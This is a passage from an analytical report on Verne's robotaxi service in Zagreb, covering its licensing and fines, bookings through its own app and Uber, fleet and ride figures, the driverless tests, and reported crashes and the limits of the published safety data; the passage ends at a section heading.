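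Because the two periods don't match, a cyclist who complains six weeks after a near miss may find that the company has already lawfully deleted the data. The recorder may not have saved any video in the first place, since a near miss without contact or hard braking might not trigger it. The interior ministry and other supervisory bodies can demand the data, but the bill does not require the company to publish any of it.

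The fines are highest for destroying evidence and for driving where the car has no permission to be:

| Offence | Who pays | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Driving outside the approved area without permission | Owner | €10,000 to €132,000; for a repeat offence, the authorities also seize the vehicle temporarily |
| Missing markings | Owner | €5,000 to €15,000 |
| Letting an unqualified or unfit operator work | Owner | €5,000 to €15,000 |
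| Deliberately obstructing a vehicle | The road user | €1,000 to €5,000 |
| Failing to store driving data or hand it over | Owner | €10,000 to €50,000 |
| Deleting driving data too early | Owner | €50,000 to €132,000 |
| Deleting saved video too early | Owner | €132,000 |

A ban would hurt Verne far more than any of these fines. The interior ministry must temporarily ban a type of fully automated vehicle from traffic if a vehicle of that type causes an incident that seriously endangers safety without an operator having intervened. The ban lasts until the fault is corrected. The owner cannot appeal the decision but can challenge it in court.

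All of Verne's robotaxis are the same model, so one serious incident on a driverless ride could stop every driverless ride in the city. If the driving software were at fault, Verne would have to wait for Pony.ai to fix it. A fleet with two kinds of car and two driving systems would be less vulnerable, but a company with about ten cars can hardly afford that.

### The licence behind the paid rides

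Verne very likely did not have the new ministry licence when it began selling rides in April. The licence requires the local authority's approval, and Večernji.hr's *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu* explains that the city must regulate how robotaxis may use its streets before it can issue one. Zagreb was still drafting that rule in December.

Of the older forms of transport, a taxi ride is the closest match to Verne's service. The transport law defines it as a trip in a passenger car for one person or a group, with one order and one payment. It allows an app to set the price if passengers can see the maximum price and the route in advance. A taxi driver needs a driver's card, and the conditions for getting one include a driving licence, an initial qualification, a minimum age of 21 and a clean record. A safety operator could meet all of these conditions and would legally be the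 driver, even if they rarely touched the wheel.

Verne's service could also be licensed as hire of a car with a driver. The public transport ordinance requires a taxi to have a TAXI sign on the roof and the company's name on the sides, while a hired car with a driver needs little more than a clean interior and a navigation device. The car's markings could therefore suggest which category applies, and the licence itself would confirm it.

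The taxi rules would also have excluded Verne's own two-seater, because a taxi needs at least four seats, including the driver's, and three or four side doors. The two-seater can carry paying passengers only under the newer rules for automated transport, whereas the Arcfox could start under the taxi rules and move to the newer ones later.

The definition of a fully automated vehicle depends on how its makers designed it, and Pony.ai designed its system to drive without supervision. On a strict reading, the Arcfoxes were therefore fully automated vehicles from the first day and needed an approved area even with someone at the wheel. The traffic safety law also uses the term "automated vehicle" for one that can drive itself for a time but may still need a driver to intervene. That describes how Verne has used the cars since April, and the authorities have probably treated them as automated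 vehicles, since the service has run in public for eight months.

If the rides count as taxi rides, they may soon face stricter rules. The bill of June 2026 would require special number plates and a separate city permit for every taxi, whereas one permit can now cover a company's whole fleet. Cities and taxi companies would have until 31 March 2027 to comply. Verne would then need a new permit for each car it added to the supervised service. The bill would not make driverless rides any easier, because it leaves the conditions for the automated transport licence unchanged.

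### Zagreb's draft rule

The city's proposal would add one point and one article to Zagreb's decision on traffic regulation. The new article would allow fully automated vehicles on all public roads and other traffic areas that are open to motor vehicles. As tportal reported on 3 December, the draft does not restrict them to particular streets, corridors or districts. It sets no maximum number of vehicles and no start date for commercial driverless rides, and it applies to every company, not only Verne.

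The Zagreb daily Jutarnji list ran a headline saying that Mayor Tomislav Tomašević was opening almost all streets to Rimac's robotaxis. The article, *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!* (Antunović, 2026), calls the change a precondition for commercial rides without an operator. That description is accurate, because even if the rule were adopted, the company would still need the city's approval, the ministry's test and the licence before it could run driverless taxis.

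Zagreb covers roughly 640 square kilometres, about seven times Verne's original service area. Even with the whole city open, where the cars go in practice will probably depend on the ministry's licence and Verne's own validation of each zone. Pedestrian streets would stay closed to them, as they are to other motor vehicles.

A broad rule helps the city as well as Verne. The city would not have to amend its traffic decision every time the company wanted to serve another district, or judge which junctions a driving system can handle. The ministries have a formal procedure for judging that, and perhaps more expertise. A rule that treats all companies alike also avoids favouring the local one.

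The draft traffic rule would not limit how many cars a licensed company can run, so Zagreb would give up a simple means of control before it has seen a commercial driverless service. The city could have started with a few districts, or with fifty cars, and raised the limit when the results were good. It might still attach conditions when it approves a company, and it can change its decision later, but relaxing a limit is easier than imposing one on a service that people already use.

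### A ride from the airport

A trip from Zagreb's airport to the main square shows how the EU, Croatian and city permissions work together. The airport is outside the city limits, in the neighbouring town of Velika Gorica.

If Verne runs the rides as a taxi service with a safety operator at the wheel, the town boundary matters only for the pick-up. A taxi company may start a ride only where it has a local permit, so Verne would need one from Velika Gorica. The operator could then drive, or let the system drive, all the way to the square.

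The city boundary also affects the route of a driverless ride from the airport, because Zagreb's rule can open only streets in Zagreb. For the first few kilometres, Verne would need either a similar rule in Velika Gorica or the transport ministry's approval to drive outside the approved area. The ministry's licence would also have to include the airport, or the car could not pick anyone up there.

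| What the ride needs | With a safety operator, as a taxi ride | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the car | Certificate of conformity or a certificate for the single car | Approval as a fully automated vehicle |
| Local traffic rule | Ordinary traffic rules | An area open to fully automated vehicles, still a draft in Zagreb |
| Local permission | Taxi permit for the place where the ride starts | Approval from the local authority |
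| Test of the service | None | Test of a sample car by the ministry's commission |
| Licence | Taxi licence | Transport ministry's licence for a named area |
| People | A driver with a taxi driver's card in every car | At least one remote intervention operator for every ten cars |
| Markings | TAXI on the roof and sides | "Fully automated vehicle" on all four sides, and the remote operator's certificate number |
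| Before the ride | Maximum price and route in the app | Maximum price and route in the app |
| Records | No special rules for automated vehicles | Data for 30 days and saved video for 90 days after certain events |

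## Carrying paying passengers with an operator in the car

With a qualified driver at the wheel, Verne could probably sell its trips as taxi rides, so it did not have to wait for the city's new traffic rule. It has sold them since 8 April, at first only through its own app and later also through Uber's.

### From the waiting list to the receipt

People who wanted a ride in April had to apply first. Verne's App Store listing directed them to a waiting list on the company's website, and they could use the app only after Verne approved them.

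An approved passenger sets pick-up and drop-off points inside the service area. Cindrić told Mrazović that the system then calculates the best and fastest route between them. According to the listing, the car "arrives precisely where you want it to", but it still has to find somewhere to stop on a busy street.

In Verne's film of the first paid ride, the app assigned Pejković a car called V45, which had the same number on a sticker on its side. The car arrived in two minutes, but Juurikas suspected that Verne had placed it nearby for the film, so that time isn't a reliable guide to an ordinary wait.

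The car pulled up at the kerb with its doors locked. An outside loudspeaker announced in Croatian that the customer should unlock the car with the app and that it would leave as soon as they arrived. The words "thank you for your patience" appear below the sensors on the roof, presumably for drivers stuck behind a robotaxi waiting for its passenger.

At launch, Verne allowed two passengers per ride and no pets. On the filmed ride, passengers had to get in and out on the right because Verne kept the left-hand door shut for safety. They could choose Croatian or English on a screen in the back, and a recorded voice reminded them to fasten their seat belts.

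Passengers start the ride themselves with a button on the rear touchscreen, according to *Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service* (Simmonds, 2026). The car will not set off until all the doors are shut and the seat belt is fastened. If passengers take too long, the screen shows a cartoon cat asking them to start as soon as possible.

During the ride, passengers can check the remaining distance, adjust the air conditioning or ask the car to pull over. When the ride goes well, the safety operator has little visible work beyond reporting odd behaviour, such as the needless slowdown in the film. Even when nothing dangerous has happened, these reports can help engineers find faults that a passenger might not notice.

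At the end of the ride, the screen switches to the right-hand camera so that passengers can check for cyclists before opening the door. They pay through the app. Pejković paid an artificially low price, as Juurikas noted, and so did the first customers.

### Where, when and for how much

The original service area of about 90 square kilometres covered the city centre, parts of the south and the airport's surroundings. Alvarez reported that by 10 September, five months later, it had grown to more than 100 square kilometres. This gradual growth fits Verne's policy of validating each new zone before opening it.

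At launch, the service ran every day from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m., according to *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*. Passengers needed other transport for later trips, such as the ride home from a late dinner or a 10 p.m. flight. It is not clear whether Verne has extended the hours since.

The introductory fare was €1.99 regardless of distance or time, so a ride from the centre to the airport cost the same as a short local trip. The App Store listing described this as an offer "for a short period only", and a later version kept the wording. In September, Alvarez called €1.99 the service's initial promotional rate, so it is unclear what passengers were paying by then.

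A flat fare this low makes early demand hard to interpret. Some passengers probably wanted a convenient way across town, while others paid two euros to try a self-driving car. Those who were curious may not come back, and the rest may return to ordinary taxis when the price rises.

### Who could book

*First commercial robotaxi service in Europe launches in Croatia* (Croatia Week, 2026) repeated the launch claim that the public could book rides. But Verne's own App Store listing, updated the same day, was a better guide for prospective riders in Zagreb. It began with the sentence "Using the app requires approval."

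Reports from a month later are consistent with this. AFP wrote of "a select number of customers", and *Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service Rolls Out in Zagreb* (Simmonds, 2026) reported that Verne was giving paid rides to selected users from the waiting list.

A waiting list is a sensible way to start with so few cars. If Verne had let in all 4,300 people who had access or were waiting in May, it would have had more than 400 users per car.

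DPA's *Croatia gets Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* (2026) gives 300 as the number of passengers carried. Pejković told Claims Journal in an interview that 300 people had access to the app, so DPA's figure is probably the same number described differently. The two counts can differ because a user can ride more than once, bring a friend or never book.

### Nine, ten or eleven cars

Juurikas counted nine cars on launch day and published Verne's photograph of them. AFP and Claims Journal reported ten in early May, and DPA reported eleven on 7 May, two days after AFP's ride.

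AFP and DPA gave different numbers of cars, and each wrote that Verne had been operating that many since 8 April. They cannot both be right if they were counting the same thing. The simplest explanation would be that Verne added a car or two during the first month, but that fits these reports only if the agencies gave the size of the fleet in May as its size at launch. Or perhaps nine cars were open for bookings on the first day, and the higher figures include a spare or a test car.

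The evidence therefore supports no more exact figure for the spring than "about ten" cars. When bookings through Uber began in August, the companies did not disclose the fleet's size, according to The Next Web's *Uber's first European AV rides go live in Zagreb*. Verne told Mrazović in October that it planned to have 30 cars in 2027.

Even eleven cars are very few for such a large area, about one for every eight to ten square kilometres. AFP reported in May that people rarely saw them on Zagreb's streets.

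### Booking through Uber

Since 19 August, people in Zagreb have been able to order a robotaxi through Uber's app without applying to Verne. A passenger requests UberX or Comfort, two of Uber's ordinary categories, and the app offers a robotaxi if one is available (Matanović, 2026, *Zagrepčani od večeras kao prvi u Europi mogu naručiti autonomno taksi vozilo*). There is no separate button for robotaxis. The app then shows details of the car and instructions for starting and ending the ride.

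Uber's arrangement opens the service to many more people, but getting a robotaxi through Uber depends partly on luck. A rider who wants one may request several rides and get a human driver every time, while others may be offered one without ever having thought about self-driving cars. Verne offers the same cars in its own app, so each Uber booking leaves one fewer for Verne's own customers.

A passenger can probably decline a robotaxi. Matanović writes that the app "offers" the ride, and that the coming months will show whether people in Zagreb prefer a human or an algorithm, which would make little sense if they had no choice. In Las Vegas, where Uber works with the American robotaxi company Motional, the app notifies passengers when it matches them with a robotaxi, and they can always switch to an ordinary ride. Uber has a reason to do the same in Zagreb, since a passenger who doesn't want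 a robotaxi and can't switch may cancel and open a competitor's app.

The price is less certain. Avto magazin's *V Zagrebu prometna revolucija* (2026) explains booking in some detail but mentions neither a fare nor terms for refusing. In Las Vegas, a robotaxi costs no more than the ride category the passenger requested. If Zagreb follows the same rule, an Uber passenger would pay the usual UberX or Comfort price, which could be several times the €1.99 that Verne charged in its own app at launch.

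This would make Uber bookings a better test of demand than Verne's own. A passenger who accepts a robotaxi when a human driver is available at the same price is at least content to ride in one. The share of offers passengers accept would therefore be useful to know, especially if Uber separated first rides from repeat rides.

The companies did not say exactly where the robotaxis can pick up Uber passengers. Reuters' *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe* (2026) mentions "key areas" that include the city centre, with coverage and availability expected to expand. These areas could cover all of Verne's service area or only part of it.

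In October, commercial rides still had an operator on board, whether passengers booked through Uber or Verne's own app, according to Vitas (2026) in *Pogledajte kako izgleda vožnja zagrebačkim ulicama u Verne taksiju bez vozača*.

### How the rides went

Journalists who tried the service in May mostly found it uneventful. Claims Journal's reporter described the car overtaking slow vehicles and steering smoothly around a manhole. In Verne's film, the car obeyed the traffic lights and left space for a cyclist at a junction.

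The manhole and the slow vehicles are better tests of the system than the traffic lights. An overly cautious system could respond to either obstacle by braking and waiting, which is safe but annoys everyone behind. To overtake, the car must detect that the next lane is free and predict that it will stay free long enough.

The robotaxi made only one hard stop in these accounts, when an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane on AFP's ride, and stopping was the right response. The slowdown in the film was unnecessary. Even a cautious error like this can create a risk for traffic behind the car, because a driver following at 70 km/h does not expect the car in front to drop to 40 for no visible reason.

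The operator never took over when AFP rode in the car. Cindrić said that "most" rides needed no intervention, which could describe very different services for passengers. Operators would have intervened in 500 of 5,000 rides if they did so on one ride in ten, and in 50 if they did so on one in a hundred.

In May, Verne reported that about 90 per cent of customers had given it four or five stars, and by September its average rating was 4.7 out of 5. These figures are consistent, because an average of 4.7 allows at most 15 per cent of ratings to be three stars or lower, each of which is at least two stars below the maximum.

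Ratings from early passengers are weak evidence of how a typical resident of Zagreb would judge the service. These passengers had joined a waiting list because they were curious, Verne had selected them, and they paid very little. Ratings also reflect only what passengers notice. Someone looking at their phone may give five stars to a ride on which the operator corrected the car's mistake.

These accounts mention no long waits or awkward pick-ups, but journalists' test rides are a poor way to find them. Cindrić himself rode along with AFP, and a company that knows a reporter is coming can make sure a car is nearby. An account from a customer who ordered a car at six on a rainy Friday evening would be better evidence.

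Waits could vary a lot depending on how many cars are free. As a rough estimate, if ten free cars stood at random points across 90 square kilometres, the nearest would be about 1.5 kilometres from a passenger on average, or perhaps 2 kilometres by road. At an average of 20 km/h, it would arrive in six minutes. With only two cars free, the wait would rise to about 13 minutes. Verne can shorten waits by parking cars where it expects orders, but a few simultaneous bookings would still make the service noticeably slower.

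### Twenty-seven rides a day

Verne told Mrazović that it had completed more than 5,000 rides between the launch and 13 October. That is about 27 rides a day over 188 days, or 2.7 per car with a fleet of ten. The disagreement about the fleet's size makes little difference here, since the daily figure per car would be 3.0 with nine cars and 2.4 with eleven.

If the cars were available for the full 14 hours a day, each one carried a customer about once every five hours. If a ride takes 40 minutes, including the drive to the passenger, a car that was busy all day could complete 21 rides, and ten cars could complete 210. Verne sold about an eighth of that. No taxi is busy all day, so the realistic maximum is lower, but Verne was still operating well below its cars' capacity.

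The fleet had driven 200,000 kilometres by September, or about 130 kilometres per car per day. If the average ride was 10 kilometres, a generous estimate for an area of this size, 27 rides a day would account for only about a fifth of the fleet's distance. The cars must have spent much of the rest driving to pick-ups, testing the system and checking new zones. In its first months, the fleet was probably used at least as much for testing as for carrying passengers.

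Verne's restrictions also kept the number of rides down. To fill 210 rides a day in May, the 300 people with access would each have had to travel about five times a week, and few people use a taxi that often, even for two euros.

Uber removed this restriction in August, but the published totals don't show whether ridership then rose. The Next Web reported at the time that Verne claimed "thousands of rides", which the companies did not break down. If that meant 2,000 rides, Verne's average rose from 15 a day before that to about 55 in the eight weeks up to mid-October. If it meant 4,000, the average fell from 30 a day to 18.

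The average of 2.7 rides per car per day would be easier to interpret if we knew how many people requested a ride and how many hours each car was open for bookings. If a car took bookings for only four hours a day, because Verne needed it for testing or had no operator on shift, it averaged one ride every hour and a half. If it took bookings for all 14 hours, it spent most of them without a customer.

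When Verne triples its fleet to 30 cars, it could carry roughly three times as many people if it is now turning away many passengers. If customers are scarce, the 30 cars would share the same 27 rides a day, an average of less than one per car.

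## Taking the operator out of the car

The safety operator on Verne's paid rides in Zagreb can correct the car's mistakes, move it when it gets stuck and help a confused passenger. Without an operator in the car, the driving system and remote staff have to do all of this. Verne has been testing driverless rides since 10 September and plans to offer them to the public in 2027.

### What the driving system has to notice

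Without an operator, the system has to detect when something is wrong. Some signs are easy to check, such as a camera that stops sending images or two computers that produce conflicting results. Others are harder to judge, such as when the car has been stuck behind a delivery van for two minutes or the system can't distinguish a plastic bag in its lane from a rock. When it detects a problem, the system can slow the car, stop somewhere safe or request help from a person.

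A mistake that the system does not detect is more dangerous, because nothing triggers it to slow down or request help, and someone watching a screen will probably see the danger too late. If the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the control centre and the person there needs another second to react, a car travelling at 80 km/h will cover about 28 metres before anyone presses a button.

Verne's staff watch the cars from a control centre but do not steer or brake from there, Avto-magazin reports. According to Mrazović, every car has a direct communication link to the operations centre in case something unforeseen happens. Remote staff are therefore useful mainly when the car has already stopped or when a passenger needs to talk to someone.

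### From Buzin to the airport

The September tests run on a 22-kilometre route between the airport and Verne's headquarters in Buzin, a business district on the southern edge of Zagreb. Passengers ride by invitation. Nobody can order a test ride in Verne's app or Uber's, according to Matanović (2026) in *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom*. Popa wrote a day later that passengers book the test rides through Uber, but he probably confused them with the paid rides, which still have an operator.

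Sia (2026) reports in *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb* that Pony.ai and Verne said they had all the approvals they needed to test with passengers on public roads. Alvarez adds that the tests come under Croatia's rules for testing prototypes. Those approvals let the companies carry guests, but they would need a licence from the transport ministry to charge for the same rides.

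The 22 kilometres probably cover both directions. Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* (2026) gives the figure as the route's total length, and *Iskušali smo robotaksi* (Pavić, 2026) describes a one-way ride of about 17 minutes. Covering 22 kilometres in that time would require an average of 78 km/h, and Verne caps the car's speed at 80. An 11-kilometre ride would average 39 km/h, which is far more plausible on a road with traffic lights.

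Because of the cap, the cars avoid the city bypass, where they would be driving at 80 km/h among much faster traffic. Vitas reports that they instead take the road towards Velika Gorica and pass the old terminal on the way to the airport. This route has more junctions and pedestrian crossings.

Avto-magazin fairly considers the route a more informative test than a few kilometres of quiet streets, but it leaves out some of the hardest driving in Zagreb. Trams do not run to Buzin or the airport, so a car on this route never has to turn left across tram tracks. It also does not enter the narrow streets of the old centre.

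### Journalists in the back seat

In October, Verne gave journalists demonstration rides on this route. Pavić's began with a briefing from a Verne employee, Martina Zubčić Dušak. He fastened his seat belt and slid a white dot across a small screen beside him, and the car set off. When Zubčić Dušak said he could "navigate" with the screen, he was afraid he would have to steer, but she meant that he could use the map and play music.

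Vitas and Mrazović both rode in the rain and found the car's behaviour flawless. Mrazović noted that it never braked hard. Rain makes the ride somewhat better evidence of the car's ability, because drops scatter laser light and blur camera images, but one wet morning doesn't show how the car would handle snow or thick fog.

Some drivers honked at the car because it kept to the traffic rules, but more of them stared at the empty seat and then smiled, according to Novi list's *Vozili smo se zagrebačkim robotaksijem* (2026), an earlier printing of Pavić's account. A robotaxi that never exceeds the speed limit is in the right, but it may still tempt an impatient driver to overtake where it isn't safe.

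The headline of tportal's *Isprobali smo Verneov robotaksi* (2026) mentions a cyclist who suddenly appeared during one ride. It would surely have mentioned a collision if there had been one. An unplanned encounter like this is stronger evidence than a smooth run through a series of traffic lights.

Even if all four journalists had perfect rides, four rides are too few to show how often the car needs help. If it needed help on one ride in ten, far too often for a commercial service, four rides in a row would still pass without trouble about two times in three. A week later, Engineers Online's *Robotaxi rijdt zonder bestuurder door Zagreb* (2026) noted that independent data on the system's performance were still limited.

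Verne also chose conditions that suited the car. The company could drive the route beforehand as often as it liked, and its guests got in outside its own offices after an employee had shown them what to do. An ordinary customer might order a car to a street with nowhere to stop, leave the door open after getting out, or be too drunk to fasten the seat belt. Taxi drivers deal with such problems every week, but guests who have just been shown what to do hardly ever cause them.

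### From invited guests to the public

Verne described its next steps to Mrazović in October:

| Stage | Who rides | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Since September 2026 | Invited passengers | 22 kilometres between Buzin and the airport |
| Next | Verne's employees at first | More than 100 kilometres of routes across Zagreb |
| 2027 | The public | The Zagreb area |

The 100 kilometres of routes are a length of road, while the service area measures more than 100 square kilometres. If the area has about ten kilometres of street per square kilometre, a rough guess for a city, the routes would cover only about a tenth of its streets. Verne would then have to validate the rest before the public launch, or open with a smaller area than it serves today.

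Employees are good passengers for this stage. They travel at rush hour and in bad weather because they have to get to work, and they can describe a fault in terms an engineer can use. But they know how the car works, so their rides will not show how a first-time passenger copes alone.

It isn't clear how many more cars Verne needs. Verne told Mrazović that the fleet should have 30 cars in 2027, but Pejković told Pavić that 30 were already in Zagreb and that more than 10,000 people were on the waiting list. Both statements can be true if Verne has the cars but has not yet put all of them into service. In that case, the 2027 launch depends on preparing and approving existing cars rather than on a delivery from China.

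The April launch statement, carried by Tech.eu, said only that the operator would come out of the car "as soon as possible". In May, Verne told AFP it was aiming for the end of the year, but the target has since slipped to 2027.

Verne has kept to the April wording, which would be hard to break. It will almost certainly miss the May target, since the city's traffic rule was still a draft in December. AFP was reporting on a service that sold rides, so most of its readers would have expected to be able to buy a driverless one. The September tests therefore don't seem to meet the target, although one could argue that they already count as driverless operation.

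Pejković told Vitas that adapting Pony.ai's system from Chinese to Croatian traffic had taken time but was now finished. If so, the delay is mainly a wait for permission, not a sign that the technology is late. But Verne plans to send its employees out first, which suggests that it still has something to learn.

### When to remove the operator

Keeping an operator in every car means paying a wage for each one, but removing operators too early could lead to a death, and one serious incident could lead to a ban on every driverless ride in the city. With a fleet this small, a few more months of wages are a minor expense compared with those risks.

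Another, less obvious drawback of waiting is that people find it hard to watch attentively for something that almost never happens. As the system improves and interventions become rarer, the operator is more likely to be distracted when one is needed, and so offers less protection in the last months before removal than in the first.

The number of interventions is a poor guide to when the operator can be removed, because it does not show what would have happened without them. Engineers can replay each intervention in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened. If, out of a hundred interventions, the car would have braked by itself half a second later in 95 but hit someone in the other five, it is not ready to run without an operator.

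Pejković prefers to learn with a small fleet. He told Pavić that the point was not to push a hundred cars into the city and only then work out what to do with them. With few cars, a fault shared by all of them can do less harm before somebody finds it, but rare faults take longer to show up. The fleet averaged about 130 kilometres per car per day up to September. At that rate, ten cars would need more than two years to drive a million kilometres, and thirty would need between eight and nine months.

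### Route by route, or everywhere at once

Verne is removing operators route by route, so it can start with easy streets and examine every junction on them before anyone rides without an operator. If it removed operators from the whole service area at once, it would have to wait until the system could handle the hardest junction there. Cars driving to the airport would keep their operators until the system could handle a tram crossing in the centre, even if the airport route was already safe.

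If roadworks close part of a single route, a car with an operator can take any detour, while a driverless car needs one that Verne has also validated. If there isn't one, the car has to wait or turn back. A network of 100 kilometres gives the cars more ways around a closure, so the next stage should make the service more dependable as well as larger.

A service that was driverless in only part of the city would confuse customers. Someone could ride from Buzin to the airport without an operator but would need one for a trip to a restaurant in the centre. The booking system would have to check every order against the approved streets and send the right kind of car. A test with invited guests avoids these problems because Verne decides where they go.

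Pony.ai also began with limited areas in China. In April 2022 Beijing allowed it to carry passengers with an empty driver's seat in Yizhuang, a suburban development zone, as long as a staff member sat in the front passenger seat. In March 2023 the city allowed it to run cars there with no staff on board. In the summer of 2025 the company received permission to charge for driverless rides in parts of Shanghai's Pudong district.

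Sia reports that the company now also sells driverless rides in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and that its cars have driven more than 40 million kilometres without a safety operator. That is about 200 times the distance the Zagreb fleet had covered by September with operators on board. This is good evidence that the system can work without an operator, but weaker evidence about Zagreb, because streets with trams pose different problems from wide roads in a Chinese development zone.

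Verne cannot copy Beijing's intermediate step in its test cars, because it has replaced the front passenger seat with a screen. A staff member would have to sit in the back, with a poorer view of the road. They could still calm a passenger or press a stop button from there, but they could do little to avoid a collision.

### One person for several cars

Croatia's rules require one remote intervention operator for every ten cars, so Verne would need three on duty for a fleet of 30. In 2025 Pony.ai was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 cars in China. How many cars one person can manage depends mostly on how often the cars need help and how long each case takes.

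As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each car needs help for three minutes once every two hours. Ten cars then keep one person busy for 15 minutes an hour, and about a quarter of requests arrive while that person is helping another car. If three people share 30 cars, all three are busy at once only about 4 per cent of the time. One person could look after 30 cars with the same workload only if each car needed help once every six hours.

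The calculation assumes that requests come at random, which is too optimistic. When a storm knocks out the traffic lights along a main road, several cars may need help within the same minute. Tests with a few cars can't reveal this problem, particularly if somebody watches each car throughout. Before the public launch, Verne could rehearse this situation by triggering requests from many cars at once.

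### When a ride goes wrong

The link to the operations centre that Mrazović describes serves for unforeseen circumstances in general, and these can differ a great deal.

If the link fails, Croatia's draft technical rules would give the car 60 seconds before it has to stop. One stopped car is mostly a nuisance, but an outage of a whole mobile network could stop the entire fleet across the city, and people could then reach the cars only by driving to them. Connecting the cars through two separate networks would make this less likely.

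A car that stops on a tram line causes trouble much faster. If a remote operator cannot get the car to move off the tracks, staff have to come and clear it. Where three tram lines share a track and each runs every ten minutes, a 20-minute wait holds up six trams in one direction. How quickly Verne's staff can reach a stranded car will therefore affect many people who don't use the service. The airport route gives staff no practice at clearing cars from tram tracks.

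When an ambulance approaches, the robotaxi has to detect the siren and work out where the ambulance is coming from and where it is heading. On a wide road, the robotaxi can pull over. In a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, a human driver might mount the kerb or edge past a red light to make room, but a system that follows every rule may stop and block the way. A remote operator who notices can confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes, but the ambulance loses time while the operator looks at the screen.

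A passenger in distress may need the operator more than the car does. On Verne's paid rides, an operator in the front can help someone who feels ill. On a driverless ride, the remote operator can talk to the passenger and call an ambulance, but cannot hold the passenger's hand or unfasten a seat belt. The hardest case is a passenger who faints without pressing anything. Pejković recommends that customers sleep during rides, so staff have to notice on a camera that the passenger is unconscious rather than asleep.

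## Judging whether the service is safe

Verne has published very little about how safely its cars drive. Most of what the public knows comes from news reports of three incidents. In two of them, another driver crashed while the robotaxi was standing still.

### A roundabout and two crashes

In late August, the Croatian news site Index published a video from the roundabout at Zagreb airport in which a Verne robotaxi appears to take another car's right of way. Many commenters concluded that robotaxis were not ready for the city's roads, according to tportal's *Prometni stručnjak o snimci robotaksija* (2026). The traffic expert Željko Marušić thought the other driver had provoked the situation and was to blame. He said somebody should establish whether the robotaxi broke a rule, but should also examine the other driver's conduct. Until then, he saw no reason to present the video as a robotaxi's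 mistake, according to Večernji list's *Prometni stručnjak analizirao incident s robotaksijem*.

Marušić is right that a short clip can mislead. But provocation only partly excuses the robotaxi, because robotaxis will keep meeting drivers who speed up to close a gap. The driverless tests had not yet begun, so an operator was presumably at the wheel and may have been steering. The car's log would show who was driving and how much room the robotaxi left.

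The first reported crash happened on 22 November at the corner of Avenija Marina Držića and Ulica kneza Branimira. One car hit another while overtaking and knocked it into the robotaxi, which Verne says was waiting at traffic lights. The police reported that three cars were involved, with some damage and no injuries. The people involved moved their vehicles off the road while the police and Verne gathered information, according to *FOTO Rimčev robotaksi sudjelovao u prometnoj nesreći, imamo reakciju iz Vernea* (Butinović and Matanović, 2026).

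Oslobođenje's *Rimčev robotaksi učestvovao u sudaru u Zagrebu* (2026) gives these details, adds that the robotaxi was empty, and cites a post by Mate Rimac. The article appeared on the evening of 8 December, when Rimac was posting about a different crash, so it probably combines the two crashes. The November crash happened at a junction well away from the route of the driverless tests, and an operator was most likely on board.

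The second crash happened in Velika Gorica, during a regular test run between Buzin and the airport. The police learned of it shortly before 7 p.m. on 8 December, according to Jutarnji list's *Krš i lom u Gorici, sudarila se četiri auta* (2026). Verne says its car had stopped at a red light when another car, an Audi according to Rimac, hit it from behind and pushed it into the vehicle in front. Nobody was in the robotaxi. Večernji list's *FOTO Rimčev robotaksi razbijen nakon što se Audi zabio u njega* reports that the crash involved four cars and injured one person, who was treated at a Zagreb hospital. Verne promised to give the police its recordings and data, and their inquiry was still open that evening.

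If these accounts are correct, the driving system did nothing wrong in either crash, and an operator could hardly have prevented them. But only the company has described how the robotaxi behaved before the December crash. A robotaxi that brakes harder than other drivers expect is more likely to be hit, even if it stops lawfully. Nothing suggests that this happened in Velika Gorica, and the log would rule it out if it shows that the car had been standing for ten seconds.

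The robotaxi in the December crash was empty, so nobody in it could warn the traffic behind or ask whether anyone was hurt. Remote staff can call an ambulance, but somebody from Verne has to drive out to do the rest.

### What nobody has published

The two useful figures from Verne are the 5,000 rides it had completed by mid-October and the 200,000 kilometres its fleet had driven by September. Verne and the Croatian authorities appear to have published none of the following:

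- the number of times operators took over, and why
- the distance the cars have driven without an operator
- a complete list of crashes, including minor ones
- the number of minimal risk manoeuvres and requests for remote help
- an official assessment of how safely the cars drive.

Croatian law does not require anyone to publish this information. Since 2021, the US federal road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and it publishes the reports. Outsiders rely on these reports to check much of what American robotaxi companies say about themselves.

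A crash in Zagreb becomes public if it is serious or unusual enough for a newspaper to report. A robotaxi that scrapes a bollard at night may leave no public record, so the three reported incidents are a minimum.

### Why the operator obscures the record

Every paid ride so far has had two drivers, the system and the operator, and the clean record of these rides belongs to both.

An operator who catches most of the system's mistakes can make the system look much safer than it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the system makes a mistake that would injure someone once every 100,000 kilometres, and the operator catches 19 out of 20 of them. The service would then have one injury crash every two million kilometres, about the same as ordinary Croatian drivers on the estimate below. Without the operator, the same software would have one every 100,000 kilometres, which is twenty times the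 rate.

Outsiders could learn more from takeovers per kilometre than from the number of crashes, because takeovers happen often enough to measure in a small fleet. But the figure depends on what Verne tells its operators. A company that tells them to take over at the slightest doubt will look worse than one that tells them to wait, even though the first is more careful. For this reason, the takeover counts that California collected from robotaxi companies for years were a poor basis for comparing companies. Such counts are better for tracking one company over time, if it keeps the same instructions and drives the same streets.

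Replaying takeovers in a simulator partly solves this problem because it lets evaluators ignore merely cautious braking and count only the takeovers that prevented a crash.

The weak point of such a simulation is how it models other road users. Once the simulated car does something different from the real one, the recording no longer shows how a cyclist would react, so the simulation has to rely on an assumption. If it assumes that cyclists always swerve in time, the system will look safe even if it isn't. Verne or Pony.ai would therefore have to publish the method along with the result, and preferably let somebody else run a sample of the cases.

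Records of hard braking and near misses would also help, because a fleet of ten cars may have several of these a week but no injury crash for years. They are only a proxy, since a system can brake smoothly and still overlook a pedestrian in dark clothing, but a rise after a software update would be an early warning.

### How much a crash-free distance proves

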